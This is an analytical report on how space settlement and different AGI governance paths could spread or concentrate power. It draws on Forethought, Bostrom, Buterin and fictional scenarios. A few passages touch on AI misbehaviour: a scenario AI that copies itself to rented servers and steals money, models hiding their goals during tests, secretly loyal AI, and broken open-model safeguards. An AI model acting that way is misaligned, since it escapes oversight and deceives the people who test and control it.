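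The sociologist Georg Simmel thought people become individuals by belonging to a unique combination of groups. A person may work with one group, worship with another and play sport with a third. Someone who leaves one of these groups loses much less than someone who leaves a town that provides their job, their church and all their friends.

Buterin wants technology to offer the same "granular" freedom of exit. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker warns users about scams and lets them turn each filter on or off, so they can drop one they distrust and keep the rest. In *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, Tang describes a Utah law, due to take effect in July 2026, that will let people move their whole network of contacts from one social media platform to another. Tang also imagines many local AI systems, each serving a particular place or group, with caps on its resources and an expiry date for its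 authority. No one system could dominate a person who belonged to many groups. However, someone would have to enforce the caps if an AI or its owners ignored them, so the problem of the highest authority remains.

Plurality also relies more on voice than Alexander's islands do. Volunteers in Taiwan have built improved copies of government websites, and ministries have adopted the popular ones. When fake investment advertisements became a national problem, 447 citizens discussed possible laws in 44 online groups, with AI summarising their proposals. Tang reports that the final package had more than 85% support across parties and that amendments passed within months. This is good evidence that online discussion can lead to legislation, although Tang helped develop these methods. It is weaker evidence about groups with opposed religions or moral codes, because hardly anyone defends fraud.

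Weyl and Tang would also change how votes count, to stop a large uniform group from always outvoting others. Under one rule, N people whose votes are closely correlated get only √N votes between them, while independent voters keep one each. A uniform majority of 90,000 would then have 300 votes and a uniform minority of 900 would have 30, cutting the majority's advantage from 100:1 to 10:1. But the same minority would also have only 30 votes against 900 independent voters, who would have 900. A close-knit religious community might therefore gain protection from a uniform majority but lose influence over its more varied neighbours.

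The rule also gives people a reason to pretend to be independent. Buterin proposes measuring correlation from the votes themselves. Each pair of voters shares one vote, which they split among the issues they agree on. In his example, three people who agree on almost everything vote yes on a proposal, and two people who agree on nothing else vote no. The three pairs of yes voters together contribute 11/12 of a vote to this issue, while the single pair of no voters contributes a whole vote and wins. Buterin says this method still gives too much influence to an attacker who controls many accounts, and that finding an ideal method is an open problem.

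Overlapping membership cannot replace territory for everyone. Buterin discusses an argument that once a new practice becomes normal, society reorganises around it and life gets harder for people who decline it, as it has for cash users in Sweden. A group that wants streets without cars, or one day a week when every shop closes, needs control over a place. The Amish keep their own schools and customs without a state of their own, while farming among other Americans and trading with them. But their exemption from high school rests on a Supreme Court ruling, and later judges could overturn such protections, as judges did in Honduras.

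## Would settling space spread power or fix it permanently?

On Earth, no community can completely escape the reach of the strongest powers, and states already own nearly all the land where a new community might start. Space has far more room. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so it could power a vast number of new habitats. A group that disliked every existing society could build one near an asteroid, or eventually leave for another star. Distance might also stop anyone from ruling all these settlements, because no order can travel faster than light.

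### How far can a ruler reach?

| Destination | Time for a signal from Earth to arrive | Time to send an order and hear the result |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | 2.6 seconds |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6 to 45 minutes |
| Neptune | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 8.5 years |
| The far side of the Milky Way | about 75,000 years | about 150,000 years |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years |

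Communication delay alone would not free settlers inside the solar system from rule by Earth. It would stop a government on Earth from directing a gunfight on Mars, but not from running the courts, taxes and police there. European empires held colonies for centuries even though a letter and its reply took many months.

Central command becomes impractical once settlement spreads from the planets to other stars. Sending a message to the nearest star and getting a reply would take eight and a half years, long enough for rebels there to replace the governor and raise an army. Earth could still write laws for nearby stars if officials there wanted to obey them. An order to the far side of the galaxy would arrive about 150,000 years after the events there that prompted it.

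Distance also keeps out anyone who might rescue settlers from their own rulers. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell, who edited *The Meaning of Liberty Beyond Earth* (2015), has long warned that space settlements could easily become tyrannies. Whoever runs the machines that make a habitat's air can threaten to stop them, or use a reasonable fear of accidents to justify watching everyone. Dissidents have nowhere to hide outside, and to leave they need a ship and another habitat that will admit them.

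Cockell has proposed "freedom engineering", which means designing habitats so that no one controls everything essential. Oxygen suits this approach quite well, because every household could own a machine that makes it. One person breathes about 0.84 kilograms a day, which the machine can make from a litre of water with roughly five kilowatt-hours of electricity. The outer hull is harder to divide up, since everyone inside depends on it.

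### Getting there first

Independent settlements also need something left to settle. Self-replicating industry is machinery that mines raw material and builds more of the same machinery. Suppose two countries send identical machines into space, and the second starts k doublings late. By the time they have used up everything within reach, the second country's share is

1 / (1 + 2^k).

If two groups' machines start from the same number and double at the same rate, the group that starts later will have a third of all the machines if it starts one doubling late, 3% if it starts five late and 0.1% if it starts ten late. For machines that double every six months, ten doublings take five years. Real expansion would be slower, because travel between planets takes months or years. The latecomer might also still reach some asteroids first.

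*3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a scenario in which a country with mines and factories in space quietly expands them until no rival can catch up. The country would first need rockets, and according to a Forethought podcast, SpaceX's Starship could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity, perhaps enough to lock rivals out of space. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites, so the leader would also have to be secure on Earth. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) reports a similar worry about the Moon, where the first nation to arrive may be able to keep others out even though international law forbids it.

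Settling other star systems might not take much longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, at close to the speed of light. Each would carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base and a radio telescope for receiving further instructions, so the group that sent them would not need to persuade any people to go.

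### How a regime could last

Past empires changed partly because the people who governed them died and their successors wanted different things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove this source of change. They consider a feature of society locked in when the range of its likely long-run outcomes has become much narrower. This can happen even if the people in charge remain free to change course, provided they are very unlikely to do so.

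In MacAskill's summary, a government could train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it, then give the AGI authority over the robots that serve as soldiers and police. The government would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy them all. As the working AIs learned and changed, it would reload an original copy to check that their goals had stayed the same. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival states could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way if each could verify what the other's machines were built to obey.

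Computers can also preserve such an AI almost perfectly. Suppose it consists of a trillion bits, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. A single copy would pick up about a million errors in the first year. If a computer compared nine copies each year and set each bit to the majority value, an error would survive only if the same bit had flipped in at least five copies that year. The chance of even one such error in ten billion years is about one in a million. This assumes errors are independent. Comparing copies would not reveal a mistake in the original, or a virus that altered all nine at once.

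Other sources of change might disappear too. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly every possible technology, new inventions no longer upset the balance of power.

A regime could build up to all this in stages. It might first secure itself for 10 years, use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves with each later period, the regime's chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly fall eventually.

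Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he calls lock-in a weak point of his case and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" (Cold Takes, *Weak point in “most important century”*). Sceptics can also point out that hardly anything in human history has stayed fixed. MacAskill replies that unpredictable change can still end in a fixed state, as when a roulette ball settles in one slot.

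Copying preserves an AI's code more reliably than it settles what a constitution means. A constitution written in 2040 would one day have to cover kinds of minds that nobody had imagined, and the original AI might have no better idea than anyone else how to apply it to them. The AI's values could drift if it were allowed to reason its way to an answer, but preventing that would require the regime to suppress a good deal of philosophy, and perhaps any technology that raises new philosophical questions. *AGI and Lock-in* also acknowledges that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could end such a regime. These are good reasons to doubt that a regime would last a billion years, but one that lasted only a few centuries might still decide who gets the galaxy.

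### Would separate settlements be safe from each other?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes space colonisation, and argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expanding into the solar system would make catastrophe more likely. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. Deudney also expects settlers on different worlds to diverge, perhaps eventually becoming different species.

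Analysts already disagree about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in Earth orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites have shifted the balance decisively towards defence. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024) analyses the doctrine of the US Space Force, which is worried enough about a first strike to make denying "first-mover advantage" one of its three tenets.

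Much greater distances seem to favour defenders. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), Beren Millidge imagines a war between two equally advanced and equally paranoid galaxy-wide civilisations, and concludes that the attacker would probably use more resources than it could gain. An invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge notes that its exhaust would then point at the defenders, and that a large fleet would probably be visible for thousands of years. The fleet must also carry its braking fuel. If the exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping from half the speed of light takes 242 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives.

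*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of the physics, concludes that defenders probably do have the advantage but rejects several steps in the argument. For instance, sails could slow a ship without fuel, though they would also reveal it. Deflecting a million-tonne projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light would take about 10²⁰ joules, much more than a nudge. But launching it would take about a million times as much energy, which still favours the defender.

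The review is less convincing about lasers, which it says could not stay focused between galaxies. The radius of a laser's spot is

1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the mirror.

An infrared beam with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, focused by a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, would spread to a radius of 29 million kilometres by the time it reached Andromeda. But a mirror as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun would reduce that radius to about 200 kilometres, and Millidge describes laser arrays built around whole stars. Fixed targets such as planets might therefore be vulnerable even at that range.

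The review also objects that assuming equal opponents nearly guarantees a stalemate. Millidge himself makes exceptions for attackers driven by hatred and for young civilisations, which an early strike could destroy with little effort. Every new settlement would be young, and most would have neighbours much closer than Andromeda. Defenders who see a projectile launched at 90% of the speed of light would have about 280,000 years of warning if it came from Andromeda, less than six months from the nearest star, and 20 seconds from Mars at its closest.

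A settlement that nobody could conquer might still be lost in a disaster that destroys the whole galaxy. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists such dangers, including vacuum decay, in which empty space would change to a more stable state and a bubble of destruction would spread at the speed of light. Stone guesses there is a 50% chance that this is possible. If it is, and each of 100 million star systems had a one in a trillion chance per year of setting it off, the galaxy would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 0.005% chance of lasting 100,000.

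### A guard on every ship

Punishment would be useless against such dangers, and news of a lesser crime might take millions of years to reach anyone willing to respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore develops an idea from *AI 2040*, that every ship leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent enforcer. The name "nightwatchman" comes from Nozick's term for a minimal state. The enforcer would be powerful enough to overrule everyone in the settlement, but it would enforce only a short code against seizing others' property, endangering the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The settlers would otherwise govern themselves, though no further ship could leave without a copy of the nightwatchman.

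If this worked, distance would no longer guarantee independence, because the speed of light limits a ruler who has to send orders but not one who travels with every ship. The settlers could live in thousands of different ways under what amounts to a single power, much as in Tegmark's sector world, though with fewer rules.

Forethought admits that choosing the code would itself be a lock-in. Legitimate authorities could send updates, but a vote across the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years. A bug shared by every nightwatchman would be disastrous, and varying the design helps only partly. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design means a 1% chance that every nightwatchman is flawed. With twenty independent designs, at least some would almost certainly be sound, but there is an 18% chance that at least one would be flawed, and one rogue system might be enough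 to destroy the rest. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the AI would keep to its code. It also suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had put the galaxies permanently out of each other's reach.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids "national appropriation" of space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. It also makes states responsible for what their companies do there. But it does not clearly settle whether a company may own what it digs up. Common Wealth's *Star Wars*, which argues for keeping space as a commons, says that until recently the usual reading ruled out private ownership of both land and extracted resources. Supporters of mining often compare it to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch even though nobody owns the water.

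Several governments have adopted the second view. American law has let citizens own and sell the resources they extract since 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021), a chapter of the US government's Economic Report of the President, argues that people will not invest in space unless the gains go to those who took the risk. That is reasonable for a small mine, but if self-replicating machines took a whole asteroid apart, owning everything extracted would be the same as owning the asteroid.

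*What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* proposes working towards an international understanding of how the treaty applies to such grabs. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that agreement may be most feasible on questions that aren't urgent, such as settling other stars. By its count, fewer than five people were researching space governance with the very long term in mind when it was written.

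### Four ways to divide a thousand stars

Suppose ten communities of equal size want 1,000 star systems. One has 60% of the wealth and 99% of the rockets, and the other nine split the rest evenly. At the auction, each spends the same share of its wealth.

| Rule | Largest community | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever arrives first keeps it | 990 | about 1 |
| Auction | 600 | about 44 |
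| Equal shares | 100 | 100 |
| Equal shares, with 200 systems kept for new communities | 80 | 80 |

If star systems are easy to defend, these holdings could last almost indefinitely. MacAskill stresses that the first allocation will strongly influence the final one, even if owners later trade. An auction would raise money that a government could divide equally, but it would still turn a temporary lead in wealth into a permanent lead in territory. Equal shares could lead to the same result if owners may sell them. If five of the poorer communities sold theirs to the richest, it would again have 600. Only the last rule leaves room for people who later want to found a community.

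Equal shares also require deciding whom to count. If digital people each receive a share, a community can enlarge its claim by copying its members. If they don't, most of the people who ever live may own nothing. The table also doesn't measure cultural diversity, since the owner of 990 systems might allow a different way of life in each, and ten equal owners might all build the same thing.

Delay would give people time to think about these questions. Forethought suggests that limits on claiming resources could take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun, or once the space economy reached 1% of Earth's. New space laws could also require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system. Forethought expects little resistance to such clauses now, because the governments and companies concerned think rapid expansion is very unlikely in the next few decades.

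But a delay works only if everyone observes it, and whoever has the most rockets has the most to gain by leaving early. Nobody could send a ship to bring the first probes back. If a probe left at 99% of the speed of light and Earth's governments agreed a year later to recall it, their radio message would take another 99 years to reach it, and the probe might not obey.

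## Which ways of building and governing AI would favour pluralism?

Whoever leads in AI will probably also lead in rockets and self-replicating machines, so how people build and govern AI in the next few years may help decide who settles space and on what terms. The five main paths are one national project, a project shared by several countries, competition among regulated companies, open development by many groups, and deliberate restraint. A pluralist can ask of each path who could seize control, what would prevent a catastrophe, whether people could reverse the decisions later, who would share the gains, and what a community could do if it wanted no part in the result.

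In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) wrote five fictional histories of the coming years, each with two endings, for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The histories help to check whether a path might lead somewhere its supporters don't expect, but they are not forecasts.

### A single national project

A government could bring its country's best researchers and chips into one secure programme, with fewer people to vet and fewer allies to consult than an international project would have. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) concedes both points, and adds that a slow international bureaucracy might fall behind its competitors or make mistakes that let AI take over. A democratic government also has more legitimacy than a company. Forethought notes elsewhere that corporate boards were never designed or tested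 for governing political power.

But this path gives one head of government enormous power. If the project came to rule everyone, one country's constitution would be the only protection against dictatorship, and foreigners would have no vote even if the constitution held.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, puts a number on this exclusion. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's people. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person has everything, would be

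1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96.

Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for worldwide share ownership is about 0.90 to 0.92, so a company that anyone could invest in would be slightly less unequal than a perfectly democratic American project. The comparison reverses if we measure the smallest fraction of humanity that could form a majority. Just over half of Americans, or about 2% of humanity, could outvote everybody else in the American project. About 1% of humanity could hold a majority in the company, because the richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth and probably a larger proportion of its shares.

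In Özcan and colleagues' arms-race scenario, the US combines the work of its three leading AI companies in a project that only 200 people know about. China soon finds out, starts its own programme and steals American models. It later proposes a pause in military AI, which the US refuses because neither side could verify it. One ending is a war over Taiwan. In the other, a nuclear stand-off leads to a truce, and the European auditors who monitor it gain so much authority that Europe becomes a third power. Three blocs then balance one another, so power is fairly dispersed. But the governments keep their best AI secret and severely restrict commercial AI, and their citizens live under constant threat of war.

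### A project shared by several countries

Forethought's alternative is "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Its nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make it easier for China to join. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work.

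The US would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The other founders could therefore block a major decision together, but could not pass one without the US.

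Details matter here. All nine founders together would have 67% of the shares, only just above two-thirds. But if companies bought the entire 23% and only shares with votes counted, the US would have

52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%

of the votes and could reach two-thirds by itself. The need for six founders to agree would then be its allies' only protection.

Forethought's plan adds physical and technical safeguards to voting. Half of the data centres would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt the model and divide the key among the founders so that at least six would be needed to unlock it. This would make it harder for the US to take the AI and ignore its partners. However, a model has to be unlocked to run, and a government that seized a data centre while the model was unlocked might not need the other founders' parts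 of the key.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty with guarantees for non-member countries. A country would be in good standing if it had neither trained a very large model without permission nor attacked a member. It would then receive part of the profits, access to some of the AI, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that wanted nothing to do with AGI could stay out and still benefit. But the project would decide who was in good standing, and after an intelligence explosion no outsider could make it keep its promises.

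The arrangement would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Voting shares would be fixed so that a country could not gain votes by creating millions of digital citizens, though Forethought admits that the shares could eventually bear little relation to population.

The original Intelsat shows that a powerful country will sometimes accept such terms. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US began with 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and a guarantee that it would never have less than 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. The US promised to renegotiate in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms, and did so. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share of votes at 40%.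 The network reached every inhabited continent within five years, and members made most decisions unanimously.

The US could safely give up its majority in Intelsat, a satellite company, because satellites did not give it the power to rule the other members. If AGI did give it that power, the US would have much less reason to renegotiate five years later. Intelsat also lost much of its business to regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001. An AGI project that banned rival training runs would not face such competition.

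Forethought would limit control to democracies, at least at first. It argues that the US would never accept a global democracy and might build AGI alone if others insisted on one. It also cites a 24-country survey in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Finally, it argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number with a say by a hundred million, while extending representation to all eight billion multiplies it by only another eighty.

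The last argument relies on people being random draws from humanity, but the founders' citizens are mostly rich and have much in common. Adding Indians, Nigerians and Indonesians could bring in whole religions and ways of life that the first hundred million barely included. India, the world's largest democracy, isn't a founder, so the proposed membership reflects power over AI more than democratic government. Excluding China from the founders is also risky, because it might build a competing project or try to stop this one. Forethought accepts that the membership is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to a single country deciding everything.

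Even a fair coalition would have a monopoly, which gives pluralists a further reason to worry. In the more hopeful ending of Özcan and colleagues' diplomacy scenario, dozens of countries license a few companies to build advanced AI, tax them at 25% and divide the revenue partly by need. Medicine and living standards improve greatly, but the licensed companies dominate the market. Governments in the scenario cooperate only after an AI copies itself to rented servers and steals money. Forethought has become more hesitant about its own plan, partly because it now gives more weight to the possibility of a fairly weak intelligence explosion.

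### Several regulated companies

Bostrom proposes open global investment, which would stay closer to what already exists. One or more companies would develop AGI, people and governments around the world could buy shares in them, and the host country would regulate them. Foreign rivals could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for each country. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any new international body, and that powerful people everywhere would want to protect companies they partly owned. A rival that shared in the profits might also have less reason to race or to sabotage the leader.

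Widely shared profits do not guarantee widely shared control. Bostrom's example has some shares with one vote, some with ten and some with a thousand. If one share in a hundred had a thousand votes and the rest had one each, the owners of that 1% would have

1,000 / 1,099 ≈ 91%

of the votes. Bostrom says the figures are only an illustration and that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed. Even then, poor countries would have little influence per person, although charities, religious organisations and governments could buy shares on their people's behalf.

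The proposal also doesn't settle how many companies there should be. In one version, governments help a single company get far ahead, perhaps by letting it buy its competitors and restricting their access to chips. That company would be a private monopoly with foreign shareholders. Having several companies would give customers and regulators more choice, but competition would make it harder for any one company to withhold a harmful product.

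This path's greatest difficulty is that investors and everyone else need opposite things from the host government. Investors need to know that it won't seize the company, so Bostrom would have it renounce nationalisation and punitive taxes and would spread the data centres across several countries. But the possibility of seizure is also one of the strongest checks on a chief executive who tries to take over the country. Bostrom answers that the government would keep its power to regulate, including the power to halt development of more advanced models. That might be enough if the government acted early. Bostrom admits that ordinary regulation would be too slow in an intelligence explosion, when much would depend on the judgement of a few people in the company and the government.

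AI companies might be able to block government policies without a coup, by threatening to withdraw their services. In Özcan and colleagues' scenario "Silicon Blackmail", three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. When the European Union plans stricter data protection, they threaten to withdraw, and the EU gives in. They make the same threat to American states that want to check hiring software for bias. Elections continue, but voters can no longer choose policies that the companies strongly oppose. Having three suppliers gives customers little protection if all three make the same threat, and reliance on them is hard to reverse once hospitals and ministries cannot work without them.

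### Open development by many groups

On an open, distributed path, no company or government would be indispensable. AI Pathways, a 2025 Foresight Institute project by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, includes a scenario based on Buterin's d/acc in which communities have their own solar panels and batteries, and local farms supplement large-scale agriculture. The most successful communities stay connected to the electricity grid and earn money by helping to stabilise it, but can disconnect during a blackout. This resembles an exit right, since a town that could manage alone for a week has more bargaining power even if it never disconnects.

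However, independence costs money. In the scenario, rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poor ones remain vulnerable. A reader of the launch announcement objected that batteries were still far too expensive to store electricity for days and farming under artificial light was inefficient.

Of the five paths, releasing open models gives dissenters the most freedom, because a community can adapt an open model without permission. It is also the hardest to reverse, because nobody can recall a model once it is released.

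Özcan and colleagues describe one good and one bad ending for this path. In the good ending, AI progress stalls, small models adapted to local languages flourish, and society has time to adjust. In the bad ending, after a breakthrough, an American company releases an open model with safeguards meant to survive retraining, but outsiders break them within months and criminals use the result to attack businesses and local governments. The US, the EU and China respond by banning the publication of large models. Small companies then have to buy protection from the developers of closed AI, so too much openness leaves control more centralised than before.

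The good ending assumed that progress would be slowing by late 2026, which has not happened. That makes defences more urgent but does not make the bad ending inevitable, since developers could still test models and give defenders early access. Openness might also spread less power than it seems. In another scenario, a leading company's public model is five months behind the one it keeps for itself.

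### Tools instead of agents

A society could also decide to build the most dangerous kinds of AI more slowly, or not at all. In the other AI Pathways scenario, tool AI, society does not build them. According to the Foresight Institute, nearly every expert interviewed for the project preferred this approach, at least in the near term. The scenario also includes public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots and pay dividends to citizens.

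For pluralists, the main attraction of building AI tools instead of AGI is that organisations would still need people. Soldiers could refuse orders and workers could strike, because tools would not replace them. This protection would weaken as the tools improved, though, because one worker with excellent tools might do the work of ten. People could also still build AGI later, when they were better prepared.

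Limiting agents would be difficult because many companies and governments want them, and it is not hard to turn a capable model into one. In the open-model scenario above, the developer withholds the software that makes its model act as an agent, but volunteers quickly write their own. A worldwide limit would therefore need an authority that could inspect computers almost everywhere. Support for a permanent limit also seems weak. A reader reported that only one of 39 people in an informal survey on the EA Forum favoured banning agents. Someone replied in the same discussion that the experts had mostly seen tool AI as an interim solution.

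### Slowing down

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies should slow down but not stop. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he announces that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He calls the delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

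The delay has a much smaller effect because the rest of Anthropic's research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He has more hope for waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to develop better ones. The table shows his median estimates, which are very uncertain and assume that the waiting period applies for as long as rapid progress lasts.

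| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, which Amodei suggests for a law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The longer waiting period has more effect because a delay to one generation of models also delays the generations it would have helped build. Even so, Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the US to pause research that improves AI and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

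Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a quicker procedure, in which the US would pause development for a month once AI reached agreed thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very little time, given that Intelsat's temporary agreement took about two years to negotiate and its permanent one took about four years to negotiate and bring into force. AI could help with the drafting, but governments would still have to decide whether to trust one another. Forethought also suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, while encouraging AI that helps with forecasting and moral reasoning. If it is technically possible to separate these abilities, countries could keep most of the benefits of AI during a slowdown.

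A badly designed slowdown can concentrate power. In Özcan and colleagues' "Unstable Pause", the US and China forbid companies to release more capable models but let them keep developing such models in secret. The public and outside researchers lose access, while two governments and a few companies get stronger AI every year. Whether a pause applies to the people who impose it matters more for pluralism than how long it lasts.

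### The paths compared

| Path | Who could seize control | What prevents a catastrophe | Can people reverse it? | Who shares the gains | Room for dissenting communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project | The head of government or the project's managers | One secure programme | Only while the constitution holds | Mainly one country's citizens | Depends on one country's laws |
| Multilateral project | The US, or the founders together | A ban on rival projects, shared keys | Yes, if members still have leverage when the terms expire | Investors, with a tenth for countries in good standing | They can abstain but not build their own AGI |
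| Regulated companies | Executives, large shareholders or the host government | Regulation and audits | Harder as customers become dependent | Shareholders, and taxpayers where governments tax the profits | They can refuse products if others exist |
| Open development | Nobody at first, but attacks may lead to central control | Strong defences | Policies yes, released models no | Anyone with enough computing power | The most, if defences work |
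| Restraint | Whoever enforces the limits or secretly breaks them | Less dangerous AI, more time | Yes, more easily than the others | Much as today, perhaps with public dividends | Much as today |

Even a country that carefully designs its approach to AI could end up with a quite different one after a single crisis. In the fictional histories, governments absorb companies into secret national projects and eventually ban open development. Rules that would still work after such a change are therefore especially valuable.

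### Rules that would suit several paths

Alex Chalmers argues for decentralisation bounded by constitutional rules. For AI, this could mean leaving most decisions to many companies, states and communities while banning all of them from doing a few things.

One such rule would forbid AI that secretly serves a particular person. Hardly anyone would defend such AI in public, and the rule makes sense whether a company or a government is in charge. Forethought's draft treaty goes further and would also forbid the project's AI from being openly loyal to any single person or country. Inspectors would need to watch training closely, because a model can hide its goals during a test. If the ban on secret loyalty worked, it would help keep power spread out, but it wouldn't reduce the power of a board that controlled its AI openly.

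Developers could also train AI to obey the law and to respect many different values. Robot soldiers that refused illegal orders would replace some of the protection that human soldiers provide by being able to refuse them. This would keep power dispersed in a country where courts can restrain the government, but perfectly law-abiding machines would concentrate power further under a dictator who writes the laws. Training AI to respect many values helps minorities get useful advice, but it doesn't disperse power if the same company still controls every copy.

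Separate control over computing power is more robust, since it does not depend on what the AI wants. Forethought's divided keys are one version, and Bostrom suggests that several parties could hold joint authority to disable important AI hardware. This spreads power but can make a system fragile. Suppose that any one of nine governments can shut everything down, and each has a 2% chance per year of doing so by mistake or under pressure. The chance of at least one shutdown in a year is then

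1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%.

Forethought mentions a variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. A single mistake would then do less damage, but if all the allies destroyed their chips, the US might still have half the computing power.

Interoperability, which lets customers take their data and AI agents to another supplier, shifts power from suppliers to users. It would greatly weaken a single company's threat to withdraw its services. In "Silicon Blackmail", the companies act together, so interoperability would have helped only if customers could have moved to an open model or a public computing centre. Public or regional computing therefore makes interoperability more useful, and it also spreads power between regions. However, it can concentrate power within a region if the government decides who may use the machines.

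Any emergency power over AI should also have an expiry date. A government might need to close data centres during an attack or forbid the release of a dangerous model, and such measures tend to outlast the emergency. An expiry date can stop a temporary concentration of power from becoming permanent, though it doesn't spread power immediately. Much depends on whether the power lapses when nobody agrees on a replacement. If it does, its holders have to persuade others to renew it; otherwise they can keep it by stalling. Forethought's draft treaty sets a deadline for agreeing on permanent terms but has no fallback if members miss it.

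### What was in place by December 2026

American policy at the end of 2026 was closest to the path of regulated companies, though with little binding regulation. In September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

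*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that none of this is legally binding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the government was considering giving the accord legal force. The audits could expose a dangerous model or a secret loyalty, but they neither spread power nor concentrate it. The companies choose the auditors and still decide what to build.

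Amodei wants a law that requires testing and places evaluators inside companies with roughly the access employees have. He would also let the government block dangerous models, even those a company uses only internally. Lifland agrees, but expects judgements about risk to be disputed because the science of assessing it is still poor. Such a law would move some power from company executives to the government. Amodei wants blocking decisions to follow a well-defined procedure, which would make that power harder to use arbitrarily or in secret.

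Anthropic's training delay may spread power very slightly, because it gives competitors six weeks to catch up. It doesn't give anyone outside the industry a share of control over AI, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

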